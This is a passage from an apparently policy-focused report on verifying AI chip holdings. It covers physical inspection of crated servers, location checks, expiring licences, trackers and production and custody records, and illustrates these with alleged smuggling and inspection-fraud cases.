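Inspectors can compare the serial numbers printed on the crate, the server and the modules with the manufacturer's records. A number that appears twice, or that the manufacturer never issued, is good evidence of fraud. However, a matching number doesn't prove that the hardware is the item on record, because labels can be moved. The chip identifier is fixed in the silicon and much harder to fake, but reading it electronically requires switching the chip on.

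| Check | Chip needs power? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting crates | No | Anything wrong inside them |
| Weighing | No | Dummies with added weight |
| Opening and looking | No | Good replicas, dead chips |
| Reading printed numbers | No | Labels moved from real hardware |
| Reading the chip identifier | Yes | Faults that leave the identifier readable |
| Running a test calculation | Yes | Little, if the inspectors control the test |

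Switching on a sample of H100 servers is practical in most warehouses. An idle server draws about 1.9 kilowatts, so inspectors could start five at a time with less than 10 kilowatts and work through all 59 in the sample in 12 batches. A test calculation needs more power, up to 10 kilowatts per server, but it can be short and would also show whether the chips are as fast as declared. Inspectors should supply the test software, since a dummy with a small computer inside could display whatever its maker wanted.

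A GB300 rack is harder to test because it needs liquid cooling and far more power. Inspectors would probably have to take a few trays to a test bench elsewhere. The owner might object because damaging a tray would be expensive and the inspectors could learn about the design. Using a bench that both sides had examined beforehand would address some of these concerns.

### Tools for electronics that are switched off

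Some detectors respond to unpowered electronics. The ranges below are typical of the equipment in general. No one seems to have published a trial of any of these tools on crated accelerators.

X-rays are the most useful tool for inspecting a declared store. A scanner built for trucks can penetrate roughly 30 centimetres of steel, which is more than enough for a crated server. The image would show whether the crate contains boards, fans and eight large heat sinks in the expected places, so an inspector could screen hundreds of crates without opening them. A replica with real heat sinks and blank boards might pass. A finer scan of a single module can show the processor and the memory stacks beside it, but someone has to take the module out first, and no X-ray can show whether a chip works.

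A nonlinear junction detector is a hand-held device that finds hidden electronics by radio. It transmits at one frequency and picks up echoes at two and three times that frequency. Semiconductors produce these echoes even when switched off, because current passes through their junctions more easily in one direction than the other. Security teams use these detectors to find listening devices in walls and furniture.

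The main limit is distance. The signal weakens with the square of the distance on the way out, the junction's echo at double the frequency grows with the square of the signal it receives, and the echo weakens again on the way back:

echo ∝ (1 ÷ r²)² × (1 ÷ r²) = 1 ÷ r⁶

The echo is 64 times weaker at twice the distance. Working ranges are therefore a few centimetres to a metre or two, and a server's metal case blocks much of the signal. Rusty metal can cause false alarms, although its echo is usually stronger at three times the original frequency. The detector also responds to any semiconductor, so it can't distinguish an accelerator from a television. It would be useful in a warehouse that supposedly contains furniture, but would add little in one full of declared electronics.

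Police forces train dogs to find phones, memory cards and drives by the smell of triphenylphosphine oxide, a chemical common in electronics. A dog can cover a room faster than a person with a detector, but it has to get close, tires quickly and can't tell one kind of electronics from another. The sealed bags that protect stored chips from moisture would probably also hold back some of the smell.

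All three tools work only when inspectors are inside the building or close to a particular crate. They make a visit to the right warehouse more likely to succeed, but do almost nothing to reduce the number of warehouses to visit.

### Dummy servers and false labels

In recent cases, American prosecutors have accused owners of AI hardware of trying to deceive inspectors about it. The largest, the replica-server case, concerns about $2.5 billion of servers that a Southeast Asian company bought from the server maker Supermicro, allegedly to pass on to customers in China. One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026) to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme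 to divert AI servers*, 2026). A co-founder of Supermicro denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and much of the story is therefore still an allegation.

The US Department of Justice alleges that the conspirators staged the replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and later used some of the same ones for an inspection by the Commerce Department. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates the Commerce Department inspection to December 2025. Security cameras allegedly recorded Sun and a broker preparing the replicas for it.

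Inspectors could have made this reuse much riskier by sharing records. If the August auditors had photographed scratches and circuit boards as well as labels, the December inspectors might have noticed that a machine from August had a new serial number. Hidden marks would also work if the host didn't know where they were. Visiting all of an owner's declared stores on the same day would prevent the owner from showing the same crates, real or fake, at more than one store.

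The choice of inspector also mattered. According to the summary of the indictment, a manager in the company's Taiwan office arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with the buyer to control access during audits. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that prosecutors also describe an auditor who missed an inspection because he was elsewhere, enjoying himself at the buyer's expense. A sampling plan offers no protection if the person carrying it out works for the host. Inspectors should come from the other side or from an international body, and the host should learn who they are and which crates they want to inspect as late as possible.

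The conspirators allegedly also produced false leases to make it seem that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers. Visiting the supposed data centre or calling the landlord would have been a better check than reading the lease.

In the New Jersey warehouse, by contrast, the hardware was real and the labels disguised it as something ordinary. The boxes had a false brand, new serial numbers and barcodes, and a false country of origin, and someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape. An inspector looking for Nvidia boxes might have walked past all of them. Inspectors therefore need to open a sample of the ordinary-looking crates as well, especially those whose labels look newer than the boxes. According to Fox, one of the accused told an employee not to put false labels on another shipment because they might look suspicious.

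An accurate inspection result can be out of date a week later. Someone could remove eight working H100s from a crate and leave its case, label and serial number unchanged. Tom's Hardware mentions schemes in which companies removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection, and an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres to pass audits before the chips were moved elsewhere. Inspectors can return without warning and draw a new sample, or use seals and cameras to keep watch between visits.

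## Can a switched-off chip be made to report where it is?

An accelerator without power can't report anything, so a location check can't find one stored in a crate. A running accelerator can give rough proof of where it is, so a verifier could require regular reports and investigate every chip that misses one. But hundreds of thousands of chips are off for ordinary reasons at any time. Expiring licences could make a hidden chip useless even if nobody found it, but the millions of accelerators already sold don't have them.

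### How a location check works

Most proposals would locate a chip by timing how long a message takes to reach it and return. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, prefers this to satellite positioning because GPS signals may not reach chips inside a data centre and researchers have faked them for about $200. The check needs a secret key inside the chip and a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known location.

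1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number, which means combining it with the secret key in a calculation that nobody without the key can do.
3. The landmark receives the signed reply, stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied. A recording of an earlier reply would fail because the number is new.
4. The landmark converts the time into a distance.

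Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so IAPS gives the limit as:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = one-way time in milliseconds × 200

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 6 milliseconds. The one-way time is 3 milliseconds, so at 200 kilometres per millisecond the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. At the full speed of light, the limit would be 900 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

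A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the reply took 24 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 2,400 kilometres of the landmark, an area that includes Hainan and most of Southeast Asia. Replies are often slow even when nobody is cheating, because internet traffic takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres, though the cities are 7,500 kilometres apart. Using several landmarks narrows the area. The best methods have a median error below 10 kilometres where landmarks are plentiful, but elsewhere the error can reach about 1,000 kilometres. The check can therefore usually confirm which country or region a chip is in, but not which building.

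None of this works on a chip stored without power. The network card that would receive the challenge is off, and so is the circuit that would sign the reply. Without a reply, there is no response time from which to calculate a distance, so the check can't narrow down where the chip is. The signing key does survive storage, so the chip could pass a check once someone powers it on.

### What a missing report means

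A chip that doesn't reply could be switched off, broken or destroyed. It could also be running on a network with no outside connection, which is how an owner would probably run a forbidden project. IAPS suggests treating chips as suspicious if they never report or if they stop reporting.

A system built on this idea would start with a list of chips, drawn from production and sales records, that gives each chip's owner and intended location. Each chip would have to pass a regular check, say once a month. If it missed one, the verifier would ask the owner to explain, and would visit the chip if the explanation was poor. Failing to produce the chip or account for it could be a violation, but missing a check would not be.

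Innocent owners would miss many reports while their chips were in storage. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were stored in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China, because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Amazon's stored racks would add 86,400 chips if each rack waited two months for power. With monthly checks, Amazon's stored chips alone would miss more than a million reports a year.

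The table compares these with a hidden stock of 20,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in two years. The figure for broken chips assumes that 1% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count are broken or offline at any time. The figure for transit covers only Amazon's deliveries, at two weeks each.

| Reason for silence | Chips silent at one time | What could confirm it |
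|---|---|---|
| Waiting for import approval in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Customs papers and a visit |
| Broken or offline | 202,000 | The dead module, or a check after repair |
| Waiting for power at Amazon | 86,400 | A visit |
| In transit to Amazon | 20,200 | Freight papers |
| Unsold, held by dealers | No good figure | Dealers' records and a visit |
| Hidden stock | 20,000 | |

Even excluding unsold chips, about 909,000 chips that nobody was hiding would not be reporting at any one time. The 20,000 hidden chips would make up 2.2% of the 929,000 not reporting, so an inspector who visited one of these at random would find a chip that wasn't hidden about 98 times in 100.

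The odds are better for someone looking for smuggled chips. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of those failed to report alongside the same 909,000, a third of the chips that failed to report would be smuggled. A missed report can therefore be a decent lead for enforcing export controls, though it is a poor one for finding a single hidden stock.

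Several changes would make the false alarms manageable. The verifier could group chips by consignment and investigate 1,200 racks in a few warehouses instead of 86,400 separate missed reports. Owners could also declare a rack as stored before its first missed report. A reply from that rack would then be the warning sign, because it would mean that someone had switched the rack on. Inspectors could check the declarations by sampling. If 123 of the 1,200 racks, equivalent to the 20,000 H100s, were missing or fake, a random sample of 28 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

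Switching stored chips on once a month to report would be much harder. For a stock of 100,000 H100s, which fills 12,500 servers, somebody would have to unpack, connect and repack more than 400 servers a day. Power would be less of a problem. If each server ran idle for an hour a month, only about 17 would be on at a time, drawing some 32 kilowatts, which most warehouses could supply. GB300 racks would also need liquid cooling at the warehouse, which would defeat much of the purpose of storing them there.

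The verifier also needs to check an owner's explanation for why a chip isn't reporting, especially a claim that it is broken. An owner of a million chips could say that 2% had failed and keep 20,000 working ones in a warehouse. The verifier should ask for the dead modules and keep or destroy them. A chip that stops reporting after a year of use also deserves more attention than one that has never been switched on, though a hidden stock could contain either kind.

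CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research group at Georgetown University, recommends centrally run timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET wants one body to know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. It also thinks the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, according to Tavenner, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. That ranking probably doesn't hold for stored chips, because a timed check can only flag them as unresponsive and someone still has to go and look.

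Cost is unlikely to decide whether chips are made to report their location. IAPS expects a simple software-based system to cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Even $12.5 million a year is less than the price of three GB300 racks.

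### Licences that run out

A verifier could also make chips that need a signed licence to keep working. The maker or an inspection body would issue each chip a licence for a limited period, and the chip would stop or slow down when it expired. IAPS describes a related idea called region locking, in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. A milder version would only slow the chip's connections to other chips, which would hurt large training runs most.

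A licence requirement could keep a hidden stock of chips from being used, even if no one found it. The owner could store the chips for years, but would have to contact the licensing body to use them, which would reveal that they existed. If the body refused a licence, the chips would not run.

The length of the licence and the way the chip measures it both matter a great deal. A chip without power can't keep time, and its owner can change the date on the server around it. If the chip counts hours of use instead, time in storage doesn't count, so a chip stored with 90 days left would still have 90 days left after five years. In 90 days, a thousand GB300 racks could complete a 10<sup>27</sup>-operation run, which the licence was meant to prevent. Even a one-day licence would allow them about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, eleven times the draft treaty's limit on training.

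In a better design, the chip would create a new random number each time it starts and accept only a licence containing that number. A licence issued before storage would then no longer work. However, every restart would need a working connection to the licensing body, even after an ordinary power cut.

Many owners would object to that dependence. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, who argues that checking a chip's location adds no real new way to attack it, but that the power to shut chips down remotely could. Outsiders might gain control of that power, or the body in charge might use it without the others' consent. Two rival governments could require both their signatures on each licence, but then either could stop the other's data centres by refusing to sign. A major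 power seems unlikely to accept that for computers its banks and hospitals use.

Chips already in use were not built to require a licence. A software update could add the requirement, but the owner of a hidden stock would not install it, and nobody can update a crated chip remotely. The licence check has to be part of the chip's hardware, or of start-up code that the owner can't replace, to stop a determined owner from bypassing it. Transformer estimates that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. If Nvidia began in 2027, chips that require a licence might arrive around 2030. Chips sold in 2026 could still be working without a licence in 2036, if ten years is a fair guess for how long they last in storage.

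Location checks could come sooner. Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the key these checks need, according to James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Transformer. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, but the owner still has to plug the chip in and let it reply.

### What the law and Nvidia require so far

No American law requires location checks yet. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Its opening lines, as reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have the Secretary of Commerce issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would require that, within 180 days, covered chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Licence holders would also have to tell the Commerce Department if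 a chip was diverted, tampered with or found outside its licensed location. The bill would add stronger protections in a later phase.

These duties apply to exports and to later transfers abroad. They would not cover chips that an American company keeps in an American warehouse, so the Act could support a limit on chip holdings but could not enforce one in the United States.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill, and Semiconductor Engineering mentions possible amendments that would let companies use in-person inspections instead. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026), the bill's lead sponsor in the House, proposed an amendment to a defence bill that begins more cautiously, with a government assessment of which mechanisms might work. In July, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Act was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill. In mid-November,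 according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it was still one of three chip-security bills being considered for inclusion.

The chip industry has opposed the mandate. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

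Nvidia has publicly objected more over trust than feasibility. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, the company said the chips had no kill switches or back doors and argued against adding any. Transformer points out that a timed location check needs neither. The objection is much stronger against a licence that expires, because that does need something close to a kill switch.

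Nvidia has also built a location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and show where they are. Nvidia announced it in December 2025, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that it was generally available for free. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can verify their chips for audits by the export-control agency. By then the tool covered over 100,000 chips, roughly 0.5% of the frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, which includes other makers' products. This is a useful trial of regular reporting, but customers can still hide chips by leaving them in their boxes.

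If an owner extracts a chip's secret key, another device could reply in the chip's name, and a crated chip would appear to be running in a declared data centre. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. A test with 100 correct identifications out of 100, for example, would still be compatible with an error rate of about 3%, or some 600,000 mistakes across 20.2 million chips. More chips also mean more pairs that might look alike. Like a key, a fingerprint used in a location check works only when the chip is on.

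### Trackers in the boxes

A tracker with its own battery avoids that limit because it works even when the chip has no power. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carries a Reuters report from that August, describes American authorities secretly placing trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to be diverted. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, some about the size of a smartphone, and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

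A tracker has to trade frequent reports against battery life. Suppose it has a phone-sized battery of 18 watt-hours, uses 0.02 watt-hours to find its position and send it, and needs 2.5 watt-hours a year to stay on standby. These are rough assumptions, but they give:

- A report every hour: about five weeks
- A report every day: a little under two years
- A report every week: about five years

A larger battery would last longer but would be harder to hide. A metal-clad warehouse may also block the signal long before the battery runs out.

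Trackers are also easy to remove or leave behind. One of Reuters' sources had seen images and videos of resellers taking them out of Dell and Supermicro servers. A tracker stays with the box or case it is in, so an owner who removes the accelerator modules and stores them elsewhere leaves it behind.

A tracker can still be useful if it lasts only a month. A shipment usually reaches its warehouse within weeks, so the tracker's last reported position may give inspectors an address they would otherwise need a witness to provide. This only helps with chips that someone suspected before delivery.

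A passive radio tag, like those in library books and passports, is the one common device that can respond without a battery, because it draws power from the reader's signal. It could last for decades in a crate. IAPS considers short-range tags a poor fit for locating chips because they can be read only from about a centimetre to 100 metres away, by a reader already in place. They would suit a declared store, where inspectors could scan hundreds of crates in an afternoon. But a scan would identify only the tag, so someone would still have to open a few crates to check whether the chips were inside.

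## Can production and custody records show that chips are missing?

Records could show that chips are missing, but only if they follow individual chips from the factory onwards. Estimates of total production are too rough for this. Even if they were typically off by only 1%, a verifier could count on noticing a hidden stock only once it reached about 665,000 chips. That is 33 times the 20,000 H100s that could complete a 10<sup>27</sup>-operation run in two years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, probably already has better records. They would show which chips exist but not where they are now.

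### The balance

A verifier can look for missing chips in the same way that a shop takes stock:

unaccounted chips = (opening stock + made + received) − (declared + sent out + failed + destroyed)

The sum works for a company, a country or the whole world. Each entry needs a supporting record, preferably one kept by someone other than the party under suspicion.

| Entry | What it covers | Record that supplies it |
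|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Chips the party had on the starting date | Makers' past production and sales records |
| Made | Chips that passed their final test during the period | Logs of the foundry (the factory that makes the silicon) and the packaging plant |
| Received | Chips bought or leased from others | Sellers' shipping records and customs entries |
| Declared | Working chips held on the closing date, including spares and crated ones | The party's declaration, checked by sampling |
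| Sent out | Chips sold, leased out or returned | Export papers, matched to the recipient's own entry |
| Failed | Dead chips that the party still holds | Repair logs and the dead modules |
| Destroyed | Chips that no longer exist | A witness's record of each chip's destruction |

The opening stock is the easiest entry to get wrong. When an agreement starts, each party makes a baseline declaration, its first full statement of what it holds. If the verifier copies the opening stock from that declaration, any chips the party left out are missing from both sides of the sum, and the balance still comes to zero. The verifier therefore has to take the opening figure from records kept by someone other than that party.

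A balance can work well for a single buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press figures for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of sending chips to China. Megaspeed started with nothing in 2023 and had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia's own checks of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, more than a third of the total. Some may have been in transit or at other sites, and Epoch AI accepts that possibly none were diverted. But both figures are close to real counts, so the gap is too large to be a rounding error.

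### Why estimates of totals are too rough

A worldwide balance would have to rely on estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to put the number of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Suppose a verifier's estimate of this total had a standard error of 1%, or 202,000 chips, so that about two thirds of such estimates would fall within 202,000 chips of the true number. Suppose also, generously, that every other entry in the balance is exact.

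The estimate will usually be off even when nobody is hiding chips, so the verifier has to choose how large a gap justifies an alarm.

- To raise a false alarm only 5% of the time, the threshold must be 1.645 × 202,000 = 332,000 chips.
- To catch a real gap 95% of the time, that gap must exceed the threshold by the same amount again, which makes 3.29 × 202,000 = 665,000 chips.

A hidden stock of 20,000 chips would set off this alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if no chips were hidden. Detecting a stock of that size reliably would require a standard error of 0.03%.

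| Standard error | In chips | Smallest gap that the verifier would catch 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 6,100 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 66,000 |
| 1% | 202,000 | 665,000 |
| 5% | 1.01 million | 3.3 million |

Public estimates are far less precise than the top row. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, yet its estimate of H100 and H200 sales for the third quarter of 2024 is 791,000, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000. Adding up many quarters cancels some errors, but not those that affect every quarter, such as a wrong price.

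Epoch AI infers Nvidia's chip sales from revenue rather than by counting chips, so an error in the assumed price changes the estimated number sold. It values the B300 at $43,000 and estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 of them in the third quarter of 2025. If the true average price was $42,000, the same revenue would correspond to about 13,000 more chips, or 33,000 H100-equivalents. A $1,000 error in the price of one product would therefore change the estimate for one quarter by more than the stock the verifier is looking for.

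The error also grows with the industry, but the number of chips needed for a forbidden run does not. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. That implies an increase from about 12.6 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 to about 33 million by mid-2026. A 1% standard error would then be 330,000, and a verifier could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.1 million or more.

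Mixing units can make chips appear to be missing when none are. Koopmanschap and Barten call their 20.2 million "chips", but the figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. They assign 1.12 million to China, whereas Epoch AI lists about 3 million Nvidia and Huawei chips of the models sold there, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Subtracting the 1.12 million from the 3 million would wrongly suggest that almost 1.9 million chips are missing. Worldwide, about 20.7 million physical chips had been sold by late 2025, which is close to the number of H100-equivalents, so the error calculation hardly changes.

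An agreement could give verifiers the makers' actual production counts, which would remove most of the guesswork about prices. Anyone with access to those counts could also track each chip individually.

### Following each chip

Item accounting tracks separately identified objects instead of a measured quantity. The verifier starts with a list of every chip and crosses off each one that somebody declares, sells or destroys. Each chip left on the list has a last known holder whom inspectors can question.

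Item accounting has errors too. If clerks got 0.1% of 20.7 million entries wrong, about 20,700 chips would look missing, as many as the verifier is trying to find. However, inspectors can clear up each wrong entry by finding the chip, whereas nobody can track down the error in a total.

Arms control offers a precedent, since its methods include declared inventories, on-site checks and unique identifiers (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Baker roughly estimates that inspections for rules on large-scale AI development in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less.

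The list should use the identifier fixed in each chip's silicon, because printed serial numbers are too easy to move. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a newsletter post by nacicankaya, describes a 2013 industry standard that provides for such an identifier. Chips begin as rectangles, called dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The factory burns a number into each die by blowing tiny fuses while it tests the wafer. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, so no two dies should have the same number.

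Once the chip has power, an inspector can read the number with inexpensive equipment through four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package.

Changing the number is much harder than reading it, because nobody can restore a blown fuse. An owner could spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but a spoiled number would look suspicious. Forgers who wanted to write a number of their choice would have to remove the package, rebuild parts of the circuit with a focused ion beam, and repackage the chip well enough to fool a laboratory. This may be possible for one chip, but doing it to 20,000 would be a large industrial project.

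nacicankaya infers from standard practice that TSMC burns such numbers into its chips and keeps an archive of them. "Most definitely" is stronger than the evidence, which includes no statement from TSMC, but the inference is reasonable because a modern factory needs this kind of record to trace its defects. The archive would still need some work before a verifier could use it. It lists dies, some of which failed their tests, and one finished accelerator can contain several dies (a B200 has two). Another record has to link each die to a module, and each module to a server.

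### What TSMC could publish now

nacicankaya proposes that TSMC protect the archive from later tampering by publishing a fingerprint of it. The method has three steps.

1. TSMC puts each chip's record through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short code. Changing one digit of the record gives a completely different code.
2. It combines the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one code remains, called the root.
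3. It publishes the root, and a new one whenever it adds a batch of chips. It can keep the records themselves and the size of each batch secret.

This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the public logs that web browsers use to check websites' certificates are also built on it. TSMC could later prove that a given chip was on the list, without showing the rest, by revealing the chip's record and one neighbouring code from each level of the tree. For a list of 20.7 million chips, 25 codes are enough, since 2<sup>25</sup> is about 33.5 million.

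The proposal guards against tampering by insiders as well as governments. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. Someone with that access might delete records of chips from a database to help smugglers. Once the root is published, any such change would be detectable because the altered list would no longer produce the same root. Publishing early helps because few people have a strong motive to falsify the list before an agreement is under negotiation.

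The root proves that nobody has changed the list since TSMC published it, but not that the list was originally complete. nacicankaya considers it contrived to worry that chips were made secretly before anyone wanted secret production. That seems fair for chips made in 2023, but less so for chips made once governments expect a limit.

Inspectors could test the list by reading the identifiers of chips drawn at random from declared data centres. If all 300 chips in a sample are on the list, there is 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the declared chips are missing from it. The sample would never include unlisted chips that went straight from the factory into a hidden stock, but finding one of them anywhere would show that the list is incomplete.

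The commitment also can't show where a chip went after it left the factory. That takes a custody record of who held the chip, where and when. nacicankaya points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which each company that handles a chip adds a digital signature to the chip's identifier when passing it on. Investigators could then start with the last company that signed for a missing chip. But a signature shows only that the company accepted a delivery on paper, so someone still has to check from time to time that the chips are in the boxes.

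According to nacicankaya, the United States and China would not have to trust each other's accounts if TSMC held a record. China might not trust that record, since TSMC is based in Taiwan and depends heavily on American customers. Publishing a root well before any dispute would reduce this concern, and independent checks on the count would reduce it further.

### Counting the parts

Accelerator makers buy parts from suppliers, whose deliveries provide a separate count of how many accelerators were made. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* names three companies that produce high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A B200 carries eight stacks, so 100,000 unrecorded B200s would need 800,000 stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.3 million B200s and B300s between January and late October 2025, so the extra 100,000 would have raised the memory needed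 for these products by about 4%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* makes this kind of comparison for the whole industry. It multiplies the estimated number of each type of chip by the number of parts it contains, allows for parts lost to defects, and compares the result with total supply. The check works better for memory and packaging than for logic wafers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. A large secret order for wafers could therefore be passed off as an order for phone or laptop processors, which would be harder to do with an equally large order for high-bandwidth memory because it has few other uses.

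Memory is also the more independent of the two better checks. TSMC makes the dies and does most of the advanced packaging, so a government that could force it to falsify its die records could probably force it to falsify its packaging records too. The memory makers are in South Korea and the United States. However, the component data measures memory in dollars, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* for that data, and converting dollars into stacks again depends on uncertain prices. A verifier would therefore need the makers' delivery counts.

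Defects limit how small a gap these checks can find. Suppose a packaging plant reports that 95% of its chips work when the true figure is 98%. For every 95 working chips it reports, it has made three more. On 2.3 million reported chips, that is about 74,000 unreported ones, each with its full set of memory and plausibly recorded as scrap. Inspectors would have to watch the plant's final test, or count the rejects, to rule this out.

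### Chips without a known owner

Knowing how many chips exist is of limited use without knowing who has them. Epoch AI's ownership data is the best public attempt to find out. When Koopmanschap and Barten used it in July 2026, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%, to named companies. Chinese customers as a group owned another 1.12 million, and other owners had the remaining 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of what Epoch AI had not traced to named companies, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

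The total had grown to 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. If 22% were still untraced, that would be about 7.3 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Auditing those five would therefore cover most of the world's stock.

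Most chips without a named owner are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on ownership lists several kinds of buyer that it hasn't fully broken down, including dozens of smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and businesses that run their own machines. Projects promoted by governments outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. All of these owners could declare their chips as soon as an agreement required it. Some of the chips without a named owner are being hidden, however. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

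Public documents can identify an unknown owner of chips, as they did with the cloud company CoreWeave. It disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and then reported its capacity every quarter. Epoch AI used the growth in capacity to estimate that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025.

That estimate includes chips waiting for power, which makes it one of the few public figures for a dormant stock. Epoch AI puts the number of waiting chips at 79,000 GPUs, but its own totals of about 520,000 GPUs owned and about 497,000 installed differ by only 23,000. In H100-equivalents the difference is about 71,000, so the 79,000 may be in that unit.

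Some chips have no user yet because they haven't been sold or delivered. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI leaves out of its ownership figures. At a selling price of $43,000 each, that would be about 490,000 B300s. The number of finished chips could be well above this, because companies value inventory at cost rather than at the selling price, or well below it, because some of the inventory is parts.

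A known owner may still be hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten treat their million or so unaccounted chips as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit holds only if none of the 15.7 million traced chips are hidden, and those chips were traced without anyone seeing them. Epoch AI mostly estimated each large customer's share of Nvidia's revenue and assigned that customer the same share of the chips, adjusted for discounts. A customer that pays 5% less than others gets about 3% more chips for its money than it would at the average price, and one that pays 10% less gets about 6% more. For a company with 2 million chips, uncertainty about the discount alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 60,000 chips.

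Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's ownership data leaves out location and counts chips as sold when Nvidia delivers them to a server maker, so a rack listed under Amazon might be on an assembly line, in one of Amazon's warehouses or running in a data centre. Google owns nearly all of its own TPUs, but outsiders can't tell which building each one is in. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project had located sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported.

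### Entries that an owner could abuse

An owner who wants to hide chips after making an honest baseline declaration has to remove them from its records. The easiest way is to report them as broken, for example by claiming that 3% of a million chips failed in a year when only 1% did.

If everyone agreed on the true failure rate, statistics would expose an owner who overreported failures. With a million chips and a 1% rate, chance alone would move the number of failures by only about 100 either way from 10,000, so it couldn't plausibly explain a report of 30,000. But the rate depends on heat, workload and manufacturing quality, which varies by batch, so an owner could always blame a hot summer or a bad batch. Public data don't provide a failure rate to compare against either. Epoch AI doesn't count retired chips, reasonably, because they are few compared with new ones.

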